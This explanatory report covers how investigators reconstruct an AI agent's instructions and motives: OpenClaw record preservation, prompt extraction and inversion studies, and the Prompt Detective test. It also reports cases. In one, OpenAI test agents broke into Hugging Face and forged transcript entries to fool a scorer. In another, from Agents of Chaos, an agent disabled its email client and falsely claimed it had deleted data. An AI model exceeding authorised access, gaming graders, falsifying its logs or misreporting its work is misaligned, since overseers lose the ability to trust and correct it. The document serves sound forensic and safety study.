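Before asking the agent why it did what it did, an investigator should stop the Gateway, the OpenClaw process that runs the agent, and copy the files while nothing can change them. The question adds text to the session, might trigger another compaction and, as Yue's case shows, can prompt the agent to rewrite its memory. The copying order matters because some records disappear sooner than others.

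1. **Session transcripts.** These can help with all three kinds of change, and they may vanish soonest. By default, according to OpenClaw, sessions from isolated scheduled jobs can disappear after 24 hours and other inactive ones after 30 days. If MJ Rathbun's attack post came from such a job, and the February version had the same defaults, that session could have been gone for five days when the operator came forward.
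2. **The workspace folder.** The copy should preserve timestamps and any hidden version-history folder. The documented types of transcript entry include none for the system prompt, so the transcript may not contain SOUL.md as the model received it. An investigator may have to combine the two, using the edits in the transcript to work out which version of the file was in force.
3. **Settings and add-ons.** These show whether something could have swapped the persona, rewritten it or restored it. Early 2026 documentation from OpenClaw also lists optional add-ons that log commands and save the session's context to the memory folder when the user starts a new session.
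4. **Backups.** A hosting company may overwrite old snapshots on a schedule, so the operator should ask it to keep them.
5. **The posts and pages the agent had read.** The transcript should include the text it fetched, but a public archive can confirm that text or replace it if the transcript is missing. Comments matter as well as posts, because Zhang and colleagues found that agreement among commenters influenced their agents more than a moderator's authority did.

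An investigator can open the wrong transcript. If the agent runs on a rented server, its sessions are stored there, not on the operator's laptop. OpenClaw also starts a new session by default with the first message after 4 a.m., so an instruction given at bedtime and a post made the next morning may be in separate files.

The operator controls all these files except the public posts and perhaps the backups. OpenClaw only appends to its transcripts, but they are text files that the operator can edit. An operator who expects a dispute can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one character does, and publish the codes immediately. The operator can then keep private emails private and still prove later that a released file is the one that existed on that day. A hash can't rule out changes made before it was published, so one published an hour after the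 post is much more useful than one published a week after.

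## Recovering a prompt from the agent's own output

When the operator stays silent, the platform releases nothing and no copy of the persona file turns up, the investigator has only what the agent writes. If the agent is still running, the obvious first step is to ask it for its instructions.

### What an agent can report

A language model produces each token from the text in its context, and it can easily repeat a passage of that text. If SOUL.md is in the system prompt, the agent can copy it into its output.

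Unlike a prompt, a motive is usually not recorded in the context. If someone asks an agent why it attacked a maintainer, the model has roughly what an outside reader would have: the post, the persona file and the question. It writes an explanation that fits them, which may be right but isn't based on a record of what happened when the model wrote the post. MJ Rathbun's post about its own configuration contains both kinds of answer, since the agent reproduced most of its persona file but could only guess who had written it.

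Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent can copy that text too if it is still in the session. The text is better evidence of why the agent acted than an explanation written afterwards, though it may leave out the deciding factor.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how accurately models copy their hidden prompts. They gave 11 models prompts they already knew, asked for the text in up to 105 different wordings, and picked the answer most likely to be correct. They counted a prompt as approximately recovered if the answer contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. They recovered between 68% and 95% of prompts this way, depending on the model. When they required every sentence to match word for word, the range fell to 43% to 74%.

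A 90% match to a 400-word persona file can still be missing 40 words, which is enough to leave out the line that matters, such as the three-word instruction "Don't stand down".

### Repeated answers

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also had to tell copied prompts from invented ones. They reset the service between requests and compared the answers. They trained a second model on 16,000 such answers to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, based on how closely the answers agreed. When this model was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time, except with Alpaca-7B, where it was right 80% of the time.

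Agreement between sessions is evidence because a model that invents a long text is unlikely to invent the same one twice. The evidence is stronger when the text is unusual. If a model with no such instruction would make up the line "You are a helpful assistant" half the time, four further sessions would all repeat it by chance about 6% of the time. A line with an odd misspelling, such as "USA 1st ammendment", would hardly ever come up twice unless the model was copying it.

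The sessions must also be independent. An agent that answers twice in one conversation can copy its first answer, and an OpenClaw agent can save that answer to a memory file and copy it in the next session. An investigator should therefore restore the original files before each request.

Even perfect agreement between sessions doesn't show that the recovered text is complete or genuine. The model may skip the same section every time, or stop at the same length limit. A recovered system prompt will also lack the contents of SKILL.md. An operator could plant a false prompt and tell the agent to recite it, and every session would then produce the same false text.

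Companies occasionally publish the real prompt, so a recovered version can be checked against it directly. *Just Ask* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.89 between the prompt xAI published for Grok and the one recovered in the study from Grok 4.1 Fast.

When an outsider questions an agent on Moltbook, a refusal doesn't suggest that the agent's SOUL.md is unusual. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes the principle "private things stay private". If an answer does come, the operator may have typed it.

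### Training a second model to infer the prompt

Prompt inversion infers a prompt from an agent's output, without needing the agent to describe its instructions. Researchers give a model many known prompts, collect its output, and train a second model, the inverter, to predict the prompts from the output. They then use the inverter on output whose prompt they don't know.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered prompts from a model's probabilities instead of its text. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which for Llama 2 means 32,000 numbers. The researchers replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts, and found traces of the change in these numbers well after the replaced word. Much of the information was in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose.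 They trained a second model on about 2.3 million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from these probabilities, and it exactly recovered 23.4% of test prompts to Llama 2 Chat. On two sets of prompts unlike its training data, it recovered 8.2% and 6.6%.

A Moltbook post doesn't include the model's token probabilities. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) used only text, but it used 64 outputs from the same hidden prompt. Later work has raised accuracy in some settings.

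| Study | What the inverter receives | Model that produced the output | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.4% |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | 64 texts | Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.1% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 successive tokens | Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | One text, with access to the model's weights | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.4% |
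| Suhail and colleagues | One text | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 64.8% |
| Suhail and colleagues | One text | Llama 2 7B Chat | 17% |

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on the first method by following the probabilities over many tokens, because some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the original model as half of the inverter. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trained an inverter from scratch to predict the previous token instead of the next one.

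The test prompts differ, so the table does not rank the methods. On Ye and colleagues' prompts, with one output per prompt, the 2024 method recovered 4.0% instead of 21.1%. The highest figure comes from a very small model and short prompts. Suhail and colleagues used prompts of 25 to 30 tokens for the final stage of training, whereas a persona file can fill a page.

#### Similar meaning, different words

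Exact recovery is the strictest measure. Researchers also report token F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of guessed tokens that are in the true prompt, with recall *R*, the share of true tokens that are in the guess:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A guessed prompt can get a high F1 score for word overlap and still mean the opposite of the true prompt. If the true prompt is "start a lobster religion" and the inverter returns "do not start a lobster religion", the guess contains all four true words plus two extra ones, so its F1 is 0.8.

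Cosine similarity is an even looser measure. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. On real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's inverter reached a cosine similarity of 0.90 but a token F1 of only 0.38, because it recovered the subject of the prompts and little of their wording.

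System prompts are difficult for the other methods too. Nazir and colleagues found them much harder to recover than user prompts, and their best token F1 on GPT Store prompts was 0.44. Ye and colleagues recovered two of 500 system prompts exactly (0.4%), though GPT-4o scored their guesses 94.2% for closeness. Results like these might be enough to show that an agent had a secretive persona, but they would not show whether the file contained a particular line, or who wrote it.

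#### What an inverter gets wrong

The length of a recovered prompt may depend more on the inverter's training than on the true prompt's length. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained their inverter on prompts of about 200 tokens. Its guesses averaged 173 tokens when the true prompts averaged 108, and 204 tokens when the true prompts averaged 433.

An inverter also can't recover an instruction that had no effect on the output. The same researchers give the example of a prompt with instructions to act as a historian, but to become a futurist if the user types a certain keyword. Without the keyword, the inverter would recover only the historian instruction. Many lines in a persona file work this way. "Don't stand down" may have little effect on an agent's posts until somebody turns the agent away, so a hundred friendly posts from before the quarrel might contain no trace of that line.

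The opposite error, adding details that weren't in the prompt, is worse for anyone investigating a viral post because it could lead them to attribute something the model generated to the operator's instructions. One of the hidden prompts asked where the speaker in an audio clip was from. The inverter used the output of Google's Gemma model to reconstruct a prompt about a man and a woman talking on a balcony. The true prompt didn't mention a balcony, so the detail probably came from Gemma's answers.

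An inverter is trained on examples in which every output has a prompt, so it returns a prompt for any text it receives, including a spontaneous post. The prompt it returns therefore isn't evidence that the agent was told to write the post.

Different prompts can lead to much the same output, so Suhail and colleagues have their inverter propose several candidates. They then give a recovered prompt back to the model to check that it produces a similar response. A match, like a successful repeat run, doesn't show that anyone used the prompt.

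### Testing a suspected prompt

The task is easier if the investigator already has a candidate prompt and only needs to check whether the agent's output looks like output produced under it. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) introduces a test for this called Prompt Detective. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes the test and applies it to hidden ideological instructions.

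1. Put the same questions to the unknown system and to a reference copy of the model with the candidate prompt, and collect several answers to each question from both.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding and average the embeddings for each system.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, pool the answers from both systems, deal them out again at random, and recalculate the similarity. Repeat this many times.

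The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is no higher than the observed one. If it is below 0.05, the prompts count as different.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on 650 pairs of prompts across four models. In some pairs, one prompt gave the model a religious outlook. In others, one prompt gave it a conspiracy belief and an instruction not to mention it, and the researchers asked only general political questions. A third set used Grok 4's real system prompt. When their results are added up, the test missed 10 of 454 real differences (2.2%) and reported a difference in 5 of 196 identical pairs (2.6%). It missed only one of the 186 hidden conspiracy beliefs, so a persona can leave a measurable trace in answers on other subjects.

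These error rates apply when the tester knows the model and chooses the questions. If the p-value is above 0.05, the result is "Insufficient evidence", which doesn't mean that the prompts match. An investigator can therefore use the test to challenge an operator's claim about a persona file but not to confirm one.

#### A small example

Suppose the operator of the imaginary agent Wren says that it runs on OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which is public. An investigator who knows which model Wren uses sets up a reference agent with that file and asks both agents two questions, four times each, in fresh sessions.

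Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic short. Each answer is either open, written (1, 0), or guarded, written (0, 1).

| Question | Wren's guarded answers | Reference agent's guarded answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do you write in your notes? | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| What do you tell your operator? | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Wren's average is (1/8, 7/8) and the reference agent's is (7/8, 1/8), so their cosine similarity is 14/50, or 0.28. For each question, there are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four, which gives 70 × 70 = 4,900 combinations for the two questions. The similarity is 0.28 or lower in 50 of them. The p-value is therefore 50/4,900, or about 1%, and the investigator can reject the claim that the two agents had the same instructions and were otherwise alike.

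If one of Wren's guarded answers to the second question had come from the reference agent instead, Wren would still have given more guarded answers, six compared with two, but the p-value would be 13% and the test would be inconclusive. With eight answers per agent, the test can detect only a large difference.

The 1% result doesn't show where the difference comes from. The operator may have added a line about secrecy to SOUL.md, or Wren's caution may come from its memory files or a rule in AGENTS.md. The investigator could give the reference agent copies of the other files and repeat the test, but this requires the operator's help. The test also measures Wren as it is now, and its files may have changed since the post.

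A detected difference in outputs may not matter. *You've Changed* (2025) used another statistic, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of word counts. The test could detect an added prompt that told the model to ignore that prompt, even though it had no visible effect on the answers.

### Why one viral post is not enough

Prompt Detective compares groups of answers by shuffling answers between them. With one viral post and one reference post, the only possible shuffle swaps them, which leaves their similarity unchanged. The p-value is therefore always 100%, however different the posts are.

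The investigator could generate more reference posts, and with at least 20, the p-value can fall below 5% if the viral post is the odd one out. But a viral post may well be the odd one out even among posts produced with the same instructions, so the test would tend to reject the true prompt.

The agent's ordinary comments are better material. Each replies to a known post, so the investigator can show that post to the reference agent and compare the two replies. With six pairs, the replies can be swapped within pairs in 64 ways, enough for a p-value as low as 3%. An active agent may have left hundreds of comments. However, the result would describe the agent's usual instructions, not a message the operator sent just before the viral post.

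#### The model is usually unknown

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that Moltbook agents run on models from several companies, sometimes more than one per agent. An inverter loses much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar model, as Suhail and colleagues' result for Llama 2 shows.

An investigator can sometimes identify the model from its output. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito gave each of six models their recovered copy of a service's prompt and checked which one behaved most like the service. This identified the right model in 71.7% of cases. An investigator who lacks the prompt can't use this method, and not knowing the model makes the prompt harder to recover.

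A provider may add text to the prompt even when it serves the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) examined 75 endpoints, or access points to models, on the marketplace OpenRouter. It found that 44% departed from the model's official format for conversations, and some added hidden system prompts. In a separate experiment, a system message containing only a single space changed the verdict of one text-based identity test for three of five models. Prompt Detective may be less sensitive than that test, but a provider's hidden prompt could still make two agents with the same SOUL.md look different.

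#### Tools and memory

The inversion studies mostly use a single prompt, sometimes followed by a question. A Moltbook post comes from a much longer context, and an inverter can't reliably identify which part of it produced a phrase. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote Moltbook's own instructions to agents to "be the friend who shows up." If an inverter returned "You are a warm and supportive companion" for a friendly comment, the investigator might attribute the warmth to SOUL.md when it came from Moltbook's instructions.

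The site's text can also change without the operator editing anything. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents fetch a second instruction file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at each check and follow it step by step. A reference agent run in June would receive June's version, even if its SOUL.md were an exact copy of one from January.

#### Human editing

Inversion relies on regularities in how a particular model writes, and editing disturbs them. In a preliminary experiment with the older model GPT-2, Ye and colleagues found that replacing or rearranging some words in its outputs made them much less useful for predicting the prompts.

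An operator who edits a post is likely to change its most striking sentence or add one. The inverter would treat that sentence as the model's output and search for an instruction that could have produced it.

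## Investigations with complete logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. As the agents' operator, OpenAI had written their instructions and kept their session logs, so investigators could read the kind of text that prompt inversion can only approximate and that is missing from the MJ Rathbun case.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a joint report the same day. That report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent each other over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents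 joined the attack, counting those that only helped prepare it.

### Which records each team had

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known weakness in a program. To pass, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capability.

| Record | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
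|---|---|---|
| Session logs | Its own stored runs | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning |
| Message board | The full storage | 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files |
| Training runs | Yes | No |
| The main model involved | Deactivated after the incident | No access |
| Period | April to July | June 26 to July 13, almost all from July 7 on |

The outside team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth of them. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the joint report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the report as a 91-page analysis.

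OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to their agents. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

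OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search for the board's location. Some were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six.

This check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records. An investigator who receives a session log from a Moltbook operator could run a similar check by searching it for each of the agent's public posts, even though the site's records are incomplete.

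### What the agents had been told

According to Wijk and colleagues' summary of the instructions, each agent had to use one specified vulnerability and would fail if it took any other approach. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Neither report mentions a person telling any agent to attack Hugging Face.

That is much stronger evidence than an operator's denial, because an order would have had to reach the agents as text, and the investigators had transcripts from nearly all of them.

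The attack nevertheless served the goal set by the assigned task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so some agents had tasks they could pass only by cheating. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

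Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard, and agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to use the board. But long, fruitless work may be how an impossible task leads an agent to look for a way around the rules.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions did conflict with the purpose of the test, which was to measure skill at exploiting a particular weakness. But the agents were pursuing a passing score, which was a goal they had been given in the task.

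A missing instruction may also have mattered. OpenAI gives research models short, generic system prompts, whereas its customers' prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. Using the customers' system prompt and software could make such attempts more than 100 times rarer.

If this preliminary result holds up, the absence of a warning explains part of what happened. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together and gave no counts. It also describes the software as ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and as the software of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

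### Requests from other agents

Other agents asked for the attack, though no human did. Once on the board, an agent received questions, offers and assignments, and some agents became coordinators. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. An agent that joined the attack because another agent assigned it a part was not acting spontaneously.

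The agents that first turned to Hugging Face are harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues trace the search for a way into Hugging Face to the agent that founded the main board. That agent had concluded that its own task was impossible and noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help. It asked the other agents about access on the morning of July 9, and another agent took up the request the next day.

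The founder may not have been the first to think of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the earliest requests on the board for material hosted on Hugging Face date to July 8, so the founder could have read one. Agents in unrelated training runs had searched the site for missing files as early as May. An investigator would have to check everything the founder had read before that morning to establish that the idea was its own.

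Most agents that encountered the attack took part. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. At least one refused after writing in its reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious.

### How the investigators inferred motive

The transcripts include the reasoning the agents wrote out before they acted. Wijk and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on July 11 and tag every reason each agent gave.

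| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the software that decides whether an agent has passed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how it worked. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The first two rows of the table would not be enough to support the conclusion, because nearly every agent gave both reasons. The team had no time to check the tags in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

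OpenAI gives a different motive, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The agents' situation favours the outside team's view. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out how to generate the flags, so they already had the answers. They had also read the paper that introduces ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They therefore had little use for an answer key and good reason to find out how the scorer worked.

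As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated. The agents' mistaken belief wasn't in their instructions, and an investigator with only the prompts and Hugging Face's server records would probably have concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers.

The written reasoning also corrected an early account of the incident. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and went on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, whereas Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, but they looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say how many agents recognised they were breaking the rules.

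### What stays uncertain

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, which gave them a motive to falsify the records that investigators later used. They developed ways to make a transcript show something other than what had happened, and at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The team found only small, obvious experiments, but a careful forgery would be much harder to notice.

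The two reports seem to disagree about whether the logs were affected. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but the outside team found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may be referring to other runs or to a separate set of logs. Anyone using the supplied transcripts should still assume that some entries are false.

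Other parts of the transcripts are missing because resetting an agent's isolated environment erased both its recent memory and the transcript of that period. Any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found its own messages and noted that it didn't remember sending them.

The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the team estimated them. When tested against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. An error that large could make a message seem to have prompted an action that came before it.

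Nobody could read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. According to Wijk and colleagues, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change with a harmless description. They found no evidence that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

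#### Written reasons and causes

Even in an accurate transcript, written reasoning may leave out the deciding factor, but there are some reasons to trust it here. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, because doing so would teach them to write what a grader rewards. The agents also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. Still, an agent that mentions its peers might have joined in without them.

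An investigator could test this by restarting copies of an agent from just before it joined and removing the other agents' messages from half of the copies. Wijk and colleagues could not run this ablation on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they don't describe running it on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training may also have played a part, as it did with Truth Terminal. OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also found that the model was sometimes rewarded during training for getting around restrictions. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent gave itself extra privileges on the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. This kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, as did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication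 between agents.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but a trend during training doesn't prove that those rewards led to the attack. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the rewards and give it the same tasks.

Outsiders can't check the explanation either. The joint investigation did not cover training, and OpenAI removed some details from the report about how it had trained and used the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, which would include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

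### Six agents with known owners

Shapira and colleagues already knew the facts that an investigator usually has to recover when they began *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, because they had set up the six agents themselves. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a known operator, whom the study calls its owner, and anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. The team also published the full log of the conversations on Discord, where people and agents exchanged most of their messages.

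In one case, a conflict over keeping information confidential ended with an agent disabling its email client. It had no tool for deleting emails, and it didn't properly check that the sensitive information was gone. Someone who saw only the disabled client could think the owner had ordered this, a stranger had talked the agent into it, or the agent had thought of it itself. With the records, an investigator can check each possibility.

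A stranger's request would be in the chat or email log, under an account other than the owner's. Its wording would show whether the stranger specified the method, as in a demand to disable the email client, or left it to the agent, as in a demand to make a secret disappear.

The owner's instructions would be in the same logs and in the workspace files. The team had encouraged the agents to set up email accounts and had given them unrestricted command-line access. These decisions made it possible for the agent to disable the email client, but they weren't an order to do it.

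If neither the owner nor a stranger named the method, the agent chose it, and the missing deletion tool helps explain why it didn't do something simpler. Shapira and colleagues discuss the case under the heading "Disproportionate Response" and treat compliance with non-owners in a separate case study, which suggests that they saw the method as the main failure. If the agent proposed disabling the client and a person agreed, they share responsibility for the choice. The order of the messages would show who suggested it.

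Sorting messages by sender works only if the accounts are genuine. In another case study in *Agents of Chaos*, someone impersonates an owner. A log of that conversation could contain an instruction that appears to come from the owner.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In several cases, an agent said it had completed a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. For example, an agent claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. An investigator with every chat message but no access to the machine could therefore still be wrong about what the agent had done.
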